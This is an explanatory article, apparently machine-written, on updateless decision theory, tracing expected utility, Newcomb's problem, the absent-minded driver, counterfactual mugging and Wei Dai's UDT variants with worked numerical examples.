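# Updateless decision theory: weighing events by the actions they call for, and its use in reasoning about existential risk

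## Expected utility, updating and policies before 2009

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. An agent who follows UDT chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes. In the more familiar approach, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes, then looks for the best action.

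The two approaches agree in everyday choices but lead to different choices in puzzles about prediction, forgetting and copies. Several writers have argued that they also differ over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. People who think about extinction often reason from facts about their own position, such as that they live early in history or that no catastrophe has yet killed everyone. In UDT, such a fact matters because of what an agent gains by responding to it well. Understanding why anyone would want such a theory requires some older decision theory, most of it simple.

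### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

The orthodox rule of choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

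EU(option) = Σ u(outcome) × P(outcome)

An agent's utilities come from its own preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. They would swap Bangkok for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam only once the chance of Cardiff reached 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

Probabilities change as evidence comes in. Imagine a family that lives below a dam. The chance that the dam fails tonight is 1 in 100, and this is the prior, the probability before any observation. A siren sounds with probability 0.9 if the dam is failing and, because the siren is a poor one, with probability 0.1 if it is not. Leaving the house costs the family 5 units of utility, and staying through a flood costs 100. The siren sounds. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis H once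 the evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In 1,000 such nights the dam fails on 10, and the siren sounds on 9 of them. It also sounds on 99 of the 990 safe nights, which makes 108 nights in all, so the posterior probability of failure when it sounds is 9/108, or 1 in 12. Updating means replacing the prior with this figure. Staying now has an expected loss of 100/12, about 8.3, against 5 for leaving, so the family should leave, although the dam has very probably held. On a silent night the posterior is 1 in 892 and the family should stay.

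The family could also have decided in advance by comparing its four possible policies. Each has a policy utility, which is the expected utility of following it, computed with the prior. This is −1 for always staying, −5 for always leaving, −0.64 for leaving only if the siren sounds, and −5.36 for leaving only if it is silent. The best policy, leaving only if the siren sounds, prescribes exactly the actions that the family would choose after updating.

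The utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation. Each term is the probability of the observation times the expected utility, given that observation, of the action the policy assigns to it. The family can maximize each term separately, and the probability does not affect which action is best, so choosing the best action after each observation gives the best policy. The result holds generally for agents with perfect recall, who remember everything they have known and done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) state in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that, for such agents, a strategy (their word for a policy) is optimal if and only if it is time consistent, meaning that the agent never reaches a point where some other strategy for the rest of the problem would do better.

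The argument assumes that what the family would do in silence does not affect how it fares when the siren sounds, and that its choice of action does not affect how likely it is to face each situation. Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle that violates the first assumption, because the agent's reward on one outcome of a coin toss depends on what the agent would pay on the other. The absent-minded driver, the main case below, violates the second.

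### Predictors and copies

Decision theorists had already split over Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes the agent should expect given that it performs them, so its followers take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Its followers take both boxes because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque one.

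The predictor need not be perfect. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through a version in which it is right 75% of the time. The policy of taking one box is then worth $750,000 and the policy of taking both $251,000, so one-boxing is better ex ante, that is, judged from before any observation. But if the predictor works from a sample of the agent's DNA taken at birth, then for a causal reasoner no commitment made later in life affects the prediction, so even a causal reasoner who plans early would plan to take both boxes.

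Some philosophers have tried to get the causal reasoner to one-box by changing its beliefs about who it is. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot be sure that it is not the simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a credence of 1/2 in each possibility, one-boxing beats two-boxing by $499,500 in expectation, even on causal grounds. The credences are harder to settle when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose it tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent then faces the choice once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Halfing gives heads a probability of 1/2, because the agent was going to face the choice in either case, while thirding gives it 1/3, because only a third of the expected occasions of choice lie in the heads world. Both terms come from the debate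 over the Sleeping Beauty problem.

The general form of this dispute is about observers, and two rules dominate it. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the world will contain one observer or ten, and you know only this and that you exist.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in a reference class, which here can include everybody. Both worlds contain observers, so your existence favours neither, and each keeps a probability of 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains, so the odds become 1 to 10 and the crowded world has a probability of 10/11.

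If you then learn that you are the first observer in your world, a follower of SSA reasons that a random draw was certain to give this result in the small world but had a 1 in 10 chance of giving it in the large one, and so raises the probability of the small world to 10/11. A follower of SIA makes the same adjustment but started out favoring the large world, so the two effects cancel and each world ends with probability 1/2. Hypotheses about human extinction differ in how many people will ever live, so the choice between SSA and SIA can greatly change an estimate of the risk.

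Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case in which chance picks one of two routes with equal probability, and the agent must act once on the first route and twice on the second, without being able to tell the occasions apart. An agent that gives the first route a probability of 1/2 will take a bet that wins $1.10 on that route and loses $1 on the other. If someone offers the bet on every occasion, the agent wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time. They call this a sort of money pump. It counts against assigning a probability of 1/2 if the agent must judge each bet separately. An agent that compared policies would see that always accepting has an expected value of −$0.45, and would refuse without having to decide what to believe about the route.

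### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example has the same structure, except that the agent's choice affects how often it has to choose. A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. To get home, he must take the second exit off the highway, and getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

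Suppose first that he cannot randomise. A policy assigns one action to each observation, and both intersections look the same to him, so he can plan either to leave (worth 0) or to continue (worth 1). He plans to continue. When he arrives at an intersection, he gives probability 1/2 to each of the two, since his plan takes him through both. Leaving now seems to be worth half of 4, which is 2, and continuing only 1, so he wants to change his mind. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences have not changed. The new decision is also unstable. If he is the kind of driver who leaves, he would have left at the first intersection, so this must be the first, and he ought to continue.

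A coin or some other random device improves the plan but does not remove the conflict. Let p be the probability that he continues at any intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. A fair coin would give 1.25. Randomising helps only because he is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following J. R. Isbell's 1957 work, that when no one can meet the same situation twice on one path, some plan without randomising always does at least as well.

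What should he believe when he reaches an intersection? Over many such trips he meets the first one every time and the second on two trips in three. The first therefore makes up 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5, of all the intersections he meets. Write α for this probability. If he now reconsiders p, and takes it that the new p will govern this intersection and any later one, his expected payoff is

α[4p(1 − p) + p²] + (1 − α)[4(1 − p) + p]

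For a fixed α of 3/5, the maximum is at p = 1/3. From the road, that choice appears to be worth 1.8 and the original plan 1.6. But if he had adopted p = 1/3 in the bar, the plan would have been worth 1, the same as driving to the motel.

The driver's calculation at an intersection returns the policy he started with only if he continues with probability p = 4/9, which makes his probability of being at the first intersection 9/13. That policy has an ex ante expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had. He also abandons the original plan if he forms beliefs as a halfer does, dividing the probability of each possible trip equally among the intersections on it. In that case, α at the original plan rises to 2/3 and he shifts to p = 5/12.

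Piccione and Rubinstein attributed the problem to a conflict between two principles that each seem harmless. One is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. The other is that a person should always maximise expected payoff given his beliefs. They added that a basic assumption of the standard theory fails here. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, the agent has no control over the states of the world, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first.

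### The reply of Aumann, Hart and Perry

The best-known reply came in the same journal issue. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agreed that the considerations differ between the bar and the road but denied any inconsistency. They argued that a driver at one intersection can decide only what he does there. He can be confident that he reasons the same way at both intersections, but he cannot set his choice at the other one from where he is. The calculation that led to p = 1/3 treats him as setting both choices at once.

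If the driver's choice at the other intersection is fixed at a 2/3 chance of continuing, leaving at this one gives him 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, an expected payoff of 8/5. Continuing from the first intersection is worth 2, because he will then leave at the next with probability 1/3 and drive on with probability 2/3. Continuing from the second is worth 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore (3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 1), also 8/5, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a general version of this result, crediting discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. Cooper and colleagues read it as showing that causal decision theory, combined with thirder beliefs, is compatible with the ex ante optimal policy wherever an agent's choices are linked only through exact copies of itself.

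*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), replaces the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car, to show that the shift in belief is harmless. The car continues at each of two intersections with probability 1/2, and the passenger, like the driver, cannot tell them apart. At the start, his probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection it is 1/3, though he has learned nothing new. He would refuse to pay $30 at the start for a ticket that returns $100 if the car reaches the end, but he would buy one at an intersection. Yet even when he evaluates it at the start, the plan to buy at every intersection is worth +$5, because he holds two tickets whenever the car reaches the end, so his plan stays the same when his probabilities change.

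The reply works for a driver who can randomise but does worse in other cases, as Wei Dai pointed out in a forum post, *the absent minded driver*. If the driver cannot randomise, no choice passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. He does better to leave at this intersection if he expects to continue at the other, and to continue here if he expects to leave there. The plan he made in the bar, to continue, is still the best available. In other problems, several choices pass the test but only one is the best plan. A driver who checks only his current action can therefore follow a bad policy and never find a reason to change it.

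Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded either. They thought the version without randomising showed the full paradox, and saw no reason why a rational driver must have a random device. They also asked why he should assume that changing his action now has no bearing on what he will do when identical circumstances recur. This seems the stronger objection, because Aumann and colleagues grant that the same reasoning occurs at both intersections, which is hard to reconcile with treating the choice at the other intersection as fixed whatever the driver decides at this one.

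In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) proposed rewriting the problem so that no agent meets the same situation twice. The driver becomes two players, each of whom treats the other's strategy as fixed. The rewritten game also has an equilibrium at p = 2/3, but Piccione and Rubinstein noticed a second one, in which one player always leaves and the other always continues. This second equilibrium has an expected value of 2, which no absent-minded driver could achieve.

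Most of the participants thus recommended the same behaviour but disagreed about why it was right. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", while admitting that they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. The driver can reach 2/3 more directly by remembering the figure, or by recalculating it at each intersection as if he were still in the bar, without ever asking where he is. Wei Dai wondered in *the absent minded driver* why Aumann and colleagues had not simply proposed this. It requires the driver to set aside a belief that plainly bears on his prospects. The 1997 exchange left open whether he is entitled to do that, and so whether a plan chosen in advance should bind him when his own beliefs on the road favour a different choice.

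## Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, 2009–2010

The absent-minded driver's trouble comes partly from not knowing where he is. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, described a case in which the agent knows exactly what has happened, yet the policy that looked best in advance still looks wrong when it's time to carry it out.

### A request for $100

Nesov set out the puzzle in a short post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a being who predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never play it again.

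Judged ex ante, a policy of refusing is worth nothing and a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Once you update on the coin landing tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov ruled out the easy ways around this problem. Someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a penalty for refusing, but you learn of it only after the toss. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so almost no version of you receives the prize.

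For the family below the dam, choosing the action that looked best after each update produced the best policy. That method fails here because the answer on tails determines the prize on heads.

Readers who would pay mostly argued from the case where the coin fell heads. Suppose Omega had come to say that it fell heads, but that you get nothing because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss the two visits were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, and the only way to be someone who pays when asked is to pay when asked. A sceptic answered that the two visits are no longer equally likely. The coin has landed, nothing will be repeated, and the $100 buys nothing. Both sides had the facts right but disagreed about which probabilities to use in making the choice.

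One reader offered a more everyday version. A prize company comes to your house with the last two tickets in a draw. They cost $100 each, and one of them must win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you and picks the loser. Two other readers agreed that they would owe Bob his $100, although the ticket is now worthless. The case shows less than it first seems to, because Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping, and he might have given you a winning ticket even if you were not the kind of person who would repay him.

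In a symmetric variant of Nesov's problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who updates sees that its payment has no effect on the prize, so it refuses and always gets nothing. An agent who pays on both sides always gains $9,900. This variant is better than Nesov's original because the agent who pays actually receives the gain, however the coin lands. For the same reason, a person could pay here and still refuse in the original.

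Another reader invented No-mega, a being as honest as Omega who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent who chooses by its prior cannot dismiss No-mega on the grounds that it has met Omega, because that would be updating on the meeting. Defenders of paying argued instead that, before any observation, meeting Omega is much more probable than a world in which No-mega is also watching and rewarding refusal. They may be right, but the decision to pay then depends on a prior about such beings, and nobody in the discussion had a method for setting one.

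### Choosing the output of a program

In August 2009 Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which described a general decision procedure under which an agent pays in Nesov's puzzle. He wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, seemed unlikely to publish his own "timeless decision theory" soon. *Updateless decision theories*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, credits Dai and Nesov jointly with inventing updateless decision theory.

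Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program called S. S receives an input X, a string of symbols that records everything the AI remembers and perceives, and must return an output Y, the decision. S can read its own code, but "run S" doesn't answer the question of what to return, because the question is what S should be.

Dai began with what follows if S returns output Y, and not another output, on input X. Any program that runs S on X as one of its parts will receive Y and continue from there. The choice of Y also logically determines what a differently written routine returns if that routine always gives the same answer as S. The connection can be partial, as when a routine agrees with S only on some inputs. These are linked decisions, and a predictor who reasons correctly about S produces one.

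Dai then treated the physical universe as a program that calls S wherever the agent has a decision to make. The agent's preferences about the universe are then preferences about how this program runs, which it tries to satisfy through the output of S. Since the agent does not know which program the universe corresponds to, it keeps a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. If what it wants in one program does not depend on what happens in another, its preferences can be represented by a fixed prior weight for each program and a utility for each way the program might run. For agents whose preferences do depend on what happens in other programs, Dai assigned utility to combinations of histories, one for each program.

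When X arrives, S goes through the outputs it could return. For each Y it estimates how every world program would run if S returned Y on input X, and in the simple case it adds up

Σ (prior weight of Pᵢ) × (expected utility of how Pᵢ runs, if S(X) = Y)

The algorithm returns the output with the largest total. The estimates come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a stand-in for a theory of logical uncertainty that he did not have. He also left open how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs.

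Dai suggested, as the default setting, the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. The agent would then have preferences over all of mathematics and influence over the parts that depend on its decisions. The procedure does not require this hypothesis, since Nesov's puzzle needs only one short program, run once for each side of the coin.

Dai swapped heads and tails in his program, but this description uses Nesov's labels. The AI starts with $100. On tails, the program calls S("tails") and subtracts $100 if the answer is "pay". On heads, it runs Omega's predictor, which examines S to work out what S("tails") would be, and adds $10,000 if the result is "pay". An S that pays ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An S that refuses ends with $100 either way, so the difference is $4,950, as before.

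Omega does not need to be a good predictor for this to work. Dai required only that returning "pay" make a prediction of "pay" more likely by a sufficient margin. With these amounts the margin is one percentage point, since each point adds $50 to the average payoff and paying subtracts $50 from it.

### What an observation does

S never changes the weight of a program, but it still uses X to pick out the places, in whichever worlds they lie, where its output will make a difference. Some world programs never call S with X and contain nothing that depends on what S would return for X. These programs run the same way whatever S returns for X, so they add the same amount to every total, and S can ignore them. Dai pointed out that S therefore does not need to set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest.

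For the family below the dam, this gives the usual answer. The siren sounds on 108 nights in 1,000, and S("siren") is called only on those nights. Over those nights, staying in the house leads to a loss of 900 units, from nine floods at 100 each, while leaving leads to a loss of 540, so the family leaves. Dividing both totals by 108 gives the expected losses of 8.3 and 5 that the family got by updating, and doesn't change which is larger.

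Dai's example was an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders, and the AI keeps the weight of each order fixed throughout. Suppose the first ball is red. That input occurs in 1,814,400 of the orders, and in 806,400 of those the second ball is also red. The AI gets the best average score by stating the ratio of these two numbers, 4/9, which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

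*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by a contributor called AlephNeil, explains when the ordinary method of updating works and when it can fail. Updating is enough for a single player who forgets nothing, since such a player can work backwards from the last move. It can fail if the player is forgetful, like the absent-minded driver, or if the world contains what AlephNeil called "telepathic robots", mechanisms whose behaviour depends on what the player would do in some situation, even if the player never reaches it. According to AlephNeil, UDT consists entirely of no longer conditioning on one's situation and choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility.

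A puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit includes a robot of this kind. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and can tell whether he will pay for the lift once they reach town. AlephNeil gave rescue a utility of 10, which paying lowers by 1, and being left behind a utility of 0. A hitchhiker who updates on having reached town compares 9 for paying with 10 for walking off. But the policy of paying is worth 9 and the policy of walking off is worth 0, because the driver leaves behind a hitchhiker who won't pay.

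AlephNeil had more trouble with the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking seems to be correlated with the lesion much as paying is correlated with Omega's prize, which would make abstaining the best policy. AlephNeil argued that UDT instead recommends smoking, because an agent choosing its own program does not accept that a lesion has already written part of it, and so ignores the correlation. One reader who liked the rest of the post thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer was close to cheating. The complaint is fair, because the rule of maximising unconditional expected utility does not specify which correlations to ignore.

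In November 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who had contributed mathematical work to the theory, tried to explain it again, admitting that he had fully understood it only two days earlier. He started from Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot tell Monday from Tuesday. Slepnev took Dai's idea to be that, although there is surely a fact about what day it is, she can act as if there were none and, until she finds out, as if it were both days. More formally, the agent assigns weights to possible universes and never revises them. To decide, it finds all its copies who have the same information and makes the choice that gives the best weighted total across all the universes.

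A reader objected that UDT throws information away. The reader argued that a gambler wants to know which cards he holds, and that nobody should buy a lottery ticket known to have lost just because the seller would have made the same offer if it had won. Slepnev replied that the gambler does use his cards. How he plays this hand doesn't affect the worlds where he was dealt another, so he can ignore those worlds when comparing his options, and UDT agrees with causal decision theory in this case. Another defender said that an updateless agent uses evidence to find out where a decision will have effects, rather than to build a picture of one true world.

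The critic conceded that the method does no harm as long as it takes no effort to check that a decision has no effects in other worlds. But the critic doubted that the problems in which it helps could ever arise, and thought that concern for one's reputation covered the realistic ones. Slepnev replied that UDT defines what an agent should try to maximise, and that a definition can be right without being a practical way to calculate. He also gave the real-life example of retaliating against a bully, which can be worth a large sacrifice because bullies leave alone the people they expect to retaliate. He conceded, however, that bullies choose their victims by ordinary causal means, so reputation could explain this example. Slepnev had a good answer to the charge of wasting information, but he did much less to show that anyone outside a thought experiment needs the theory, and he said he was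 still undecided about accepting it.

Someone later asked under the same post how paying on tails can affect the heads world, where nobody sees tails, if a decision cannot affect worlds in which the agent has different information. It can because anyone in the heads world who works out what the agent would do on seeing tails is running the agent's reasoning with "tails" as its input. That world therefore contains a call to S with that input, even though the input is false there. The model of the agent's behaviour has to be accurate enough, but it does not have to be a conscious simulation. Updating gives the right answer in the urn and dam cases because only worlds that fit the observation contain a call with that observation as input.

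### Two copies who must answer differently

Under Dai's 2009 procedure, an agent chooses an output for one input at a time. In February 2010 he described a problem that this procedure cannot solve. Omega tells you that it has copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

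The copy with input 1 has to estimate what the other copy will do if it answers A itself. If it concludes that the other copy will answer A too, the same reasoning holds for B, and both answers look worthless, although winning is plainly possible. If it concludes instead that the other copy will always give the opposite answer, both answers seem to win, and it may as well say A. The copy with input 2 reasons the same way and also says A, so they get nothing.

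Dai's repair was to put the input aside and choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. There are four:

| Answer to input 1 | Answer to input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows tie. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for example in favour of the third row. Each copy looks up its own number only after choosing a row, and the first then answers A and the second answers B. Dai named the repaired procedure UDT1.1 and the original UDT1.

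In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) wrote out the two versions side by side. Let E be a combined history of all the world programs, U(E) its utility, and M the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to E.

UDT1: on input X, find the output Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), and return Y.

UDT1.1: find the mapping f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E), and on input X return f(X).

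A mapping of this kind is a policy, and the second sum is its policy utility. Since X does not appear in that sum, the agent can do the calculation once, before it has observed anything, and then look up the output for whatever input it receives. A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already suggested something similar, which was to imagine that the program's creator had time to write a table of the best output for every possible input, and to return the entry for X. The number of policies to compare grows quickly, and reaches ten billion with ten inputs and ten possible outputs for each.

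Some readers thought the two-copies problem was too easy. One noticed that 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B, and trusted his copy to notice it too. Dai replied that he wanted an algorithm that solves this problem and every other it might meet, not an explanation of how a person would get the $10, and he had shown that reasoning about the links between decisions was not enough. Another defence of UDT1 was that it succeeds if copy 1's mathematical intuition predicts that copy 2 will say B, and copy 2's predicts that copy 1 will say A. This is true, but a critic objected that it assumes the right answer.

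UDT1 can fail even when the best policy is obvious. In one example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If a UDT1 agent expects that it would have chosen $10 in that case, its best choice now is also $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses $20. Dai had found the same weakness in Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply to the absent-minded driver problem.

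The repair depends on the agents running the same program. Two agents with different code might break the tie between the last two rows of the table differently, and if Omega had labelled the agents with a spade and a club, they might not even put the labels in the same order. Dai concluded that if linked decisions do not guarantee a good result among copies who want the same thing, they are unlikely to produce fair bargains between agents who want different things.

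### Policy selection and updatelessness

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) separated two ideas in Dai's theory, the first of which they called "policy selection". They illustrated it with an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who can predict what it will do. The researcher has built a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI sends $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. An AI that updates on the virus's release would pay, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. If the AI has a policy of refusing, the researcher does not release it.

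Soares and Fallenstein argued that wherever choosing a policy and updating first give different results, choosing a policy does better. An agent that chooses among policies can always choose to act on its updated beliefs, but some policies are unavailable to an agent that updates first. This argument is correct if "better" means greater policy utility. Someone who has already seen tails, and counts only what can still be won or lost, will not accept that measure. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that it may seem strange for an agent to refuse to condition on what it observes. They wrote that, in a sense, the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

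The idea is older than Dai's post. Soares and Fallenstein traced it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and to work by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in 2004. Soares and Fallenstein also noted that Christopher Meacham proposed a similar procedure in 2010.

Policy selection does not help a causal reasoner if the researcher has already read the AI's original code, because no action or policy the AI chooses now can cause a change in what the researcher read. Similarly, no later commitment can affect what a predictor learns from DNA taken at birth. To refuse when the researcher has already read its code, the agent must reason about what its algorithm returns wherever anyone runs or studies it. This was the second idea. Soares and Fallenstein said that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had each found it independently, but Soares and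 Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory way to make it precise.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, drew the distinction more exactly. A causal graph shows variables as points and influences as arrows. In a mechanised graph, each variable has a partner, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to whatever influences it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, and with only one decision in the problem that is the same thing as its policy. The arrow to a predictor's forecast starts from the rule and not from the action. With U for utility, and "do" for setting a variable from outside, a causal reasoner who updates and one who does not maximise different quantities:

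Updating: E[U | do(action), observations]

Updateless: E[U | do(decision rule)]

They tested this on a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box always holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1 million in the other box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who updates on seeing the full box treats the million as settled and takes the $1,000 too. Such agents average $11,000, because they nearly always find the box empty. An agent who takes only that box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, averages $990,010.

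The agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single action, and it must do so without conditioning on what it sees in the box. If it chooses a rule but still conditions on the box being full, the contents remain settled and it takes both boxes. For this reason MacDermott and colleagues preferred the word "updateless" to "policy selection". They also showed why the predictor must forecast the agent's response to one particular observation. If it forecast only whether the agent would take one box, it would always be wrong about an agent that does so only when the million is missing.

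They then combined both updating and updatelessness with each of three ways of connecting a choice to its results: evidential, causal and functional. The functional way sets the output of the agent's algorithm wherever the algorithm occurs. The last column below is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of the agent. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

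| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, updating | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

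In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, all three updating theories take two boxes and all three updateless ones take one. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, there is nothing to observe, so updatelessness makes no difference and only the causal theories defect. Dai meant UDT to be evidential. MacDermott and colleagues preferred to classify it as functional, but admitted that the comparison is hard without a formal definition. They also identified a difficulty for every functional theory. An experimenter can assign actions or decision rules to people at random and record what happens, but nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn from observation or experiment what the world would be like if an algorithm returned a different output everywhere it runs.

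## How the theory weighs an event

Dai's repaired procedure compares whole policies, which makes it hard to see what any one observation contributes. Rearranging the formula slightly makes each observation's contribution explicit. It also shows why an agent that never updates usually acts just like one that does, and when the two act differently.

### The stake of an event

Write m(w) for the prior weight of a possible world w, with the weights adding up to 1, and u(w, π) for the expected utility of how that world goes if the agent follows policy π. The policy utility is

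U(π) = Σ m(w) × u(w, π)

Now take an event o that the agent might observe, and hold the rest of the policy fixed. Let U(o → a) be the policy utility when the agent responds to o with action a, and choose some response d as the default, usually to carry on as before. The stake of o is the policy utility that the best response gains over the default:

stake(o) = max U(o → a) − U(o → d)

where the maximum is over the available actions.

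Suppose that the response to o makes a difference only in worlds where o occurs, and that the agent responds once in each of them. In every other world the outcome is the same whether the policy assigns a or d, so those terms cancel. What remains is a sum over the worlds that contain o:

U(o → a) − U(o → d) = Σ m(w) × [u(w, a) − u(w, d)]

The weights of these worlds add up to P(o), the prior probability of the event. Dividing each m(w) by P(o) gives the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to w once o has occurred. The sum is therefore equal to

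P(o) × E[gain from a over d | o]

An agent that updates compares actions by their conditional expectation, while a UDT agent first multiplies that expectation by P(o). Since P(o) is the same for every action, both agents rank the actions in the same order.

For example, a danger might have a prior probability of 1%, with an alarm that sounds in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. Acting gains 1,000 units of utility if the danger is real and loses 10 if it is not. The default is to do nothing.

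| World | Prior weight | Effect of acting | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, alarm sounds | 0.009 | +1,000 | +9 |
| Safe, alarm sounds | 0.0495 | −10 | −0.495 |
| Danger, alarm silent | 0.001 | +1,000 | +1 |
| Safe, alarm silent | 0.9405 | −10 | −9.405 |

The first two rows give the alarm a stake of 8.505. An agent that updates on hearing the alarm calculates that the danger is real with probability 0.009/0.0585, or 2/13, where 0.0585 is the probability that the alarm sounds. Acting then has an expected gain of about 145.4, so this agent also acts. Multiplying that gain by 0.0585 gives the same stake of 8.505. When the alarm is silent, acting would lose 8.405 in policy utility, so the best response is the default and silence has a stake of zero.

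The stake depends on the chosen default. For an agent that would otherwise always act, the alarm has a stake of zero and silence has a stake of 8.405, because the agent can avoid the cost of acting when the alarm is silent. Always acting is worth 0.1, slightly more than never acting, so 8.405 is also the alarm's value of information, which is what the alarm is worth to someone who would otherwise have to pick one action for all cases.

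A surprising event can have a stake of zero. A test may raise the probability of an incurable disease from 1% to 99%, but the result has no stake if the patient would live the same way in either case. A low stake is still no reason to ignore an event that has happened. If an event has a probability of one in a million and the right response to it then gains a million units, its stake is only 1, and preparing for it is worth little. Once it occurs, however, a UDT agent responds as readily as an agent that updates, because the event's low probability reduces the value of every response by the same factor.

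### When updating gives a different answer

The derivation assumed that the response to an event matters only in worlds where the event occurs, and that the agent carries it out no more than once in any world. Either assumption can fail, as AlephNeil's examples of telepathic robots and forgetful players show. Small changes to the alarm case show how these failures affect the numbers.

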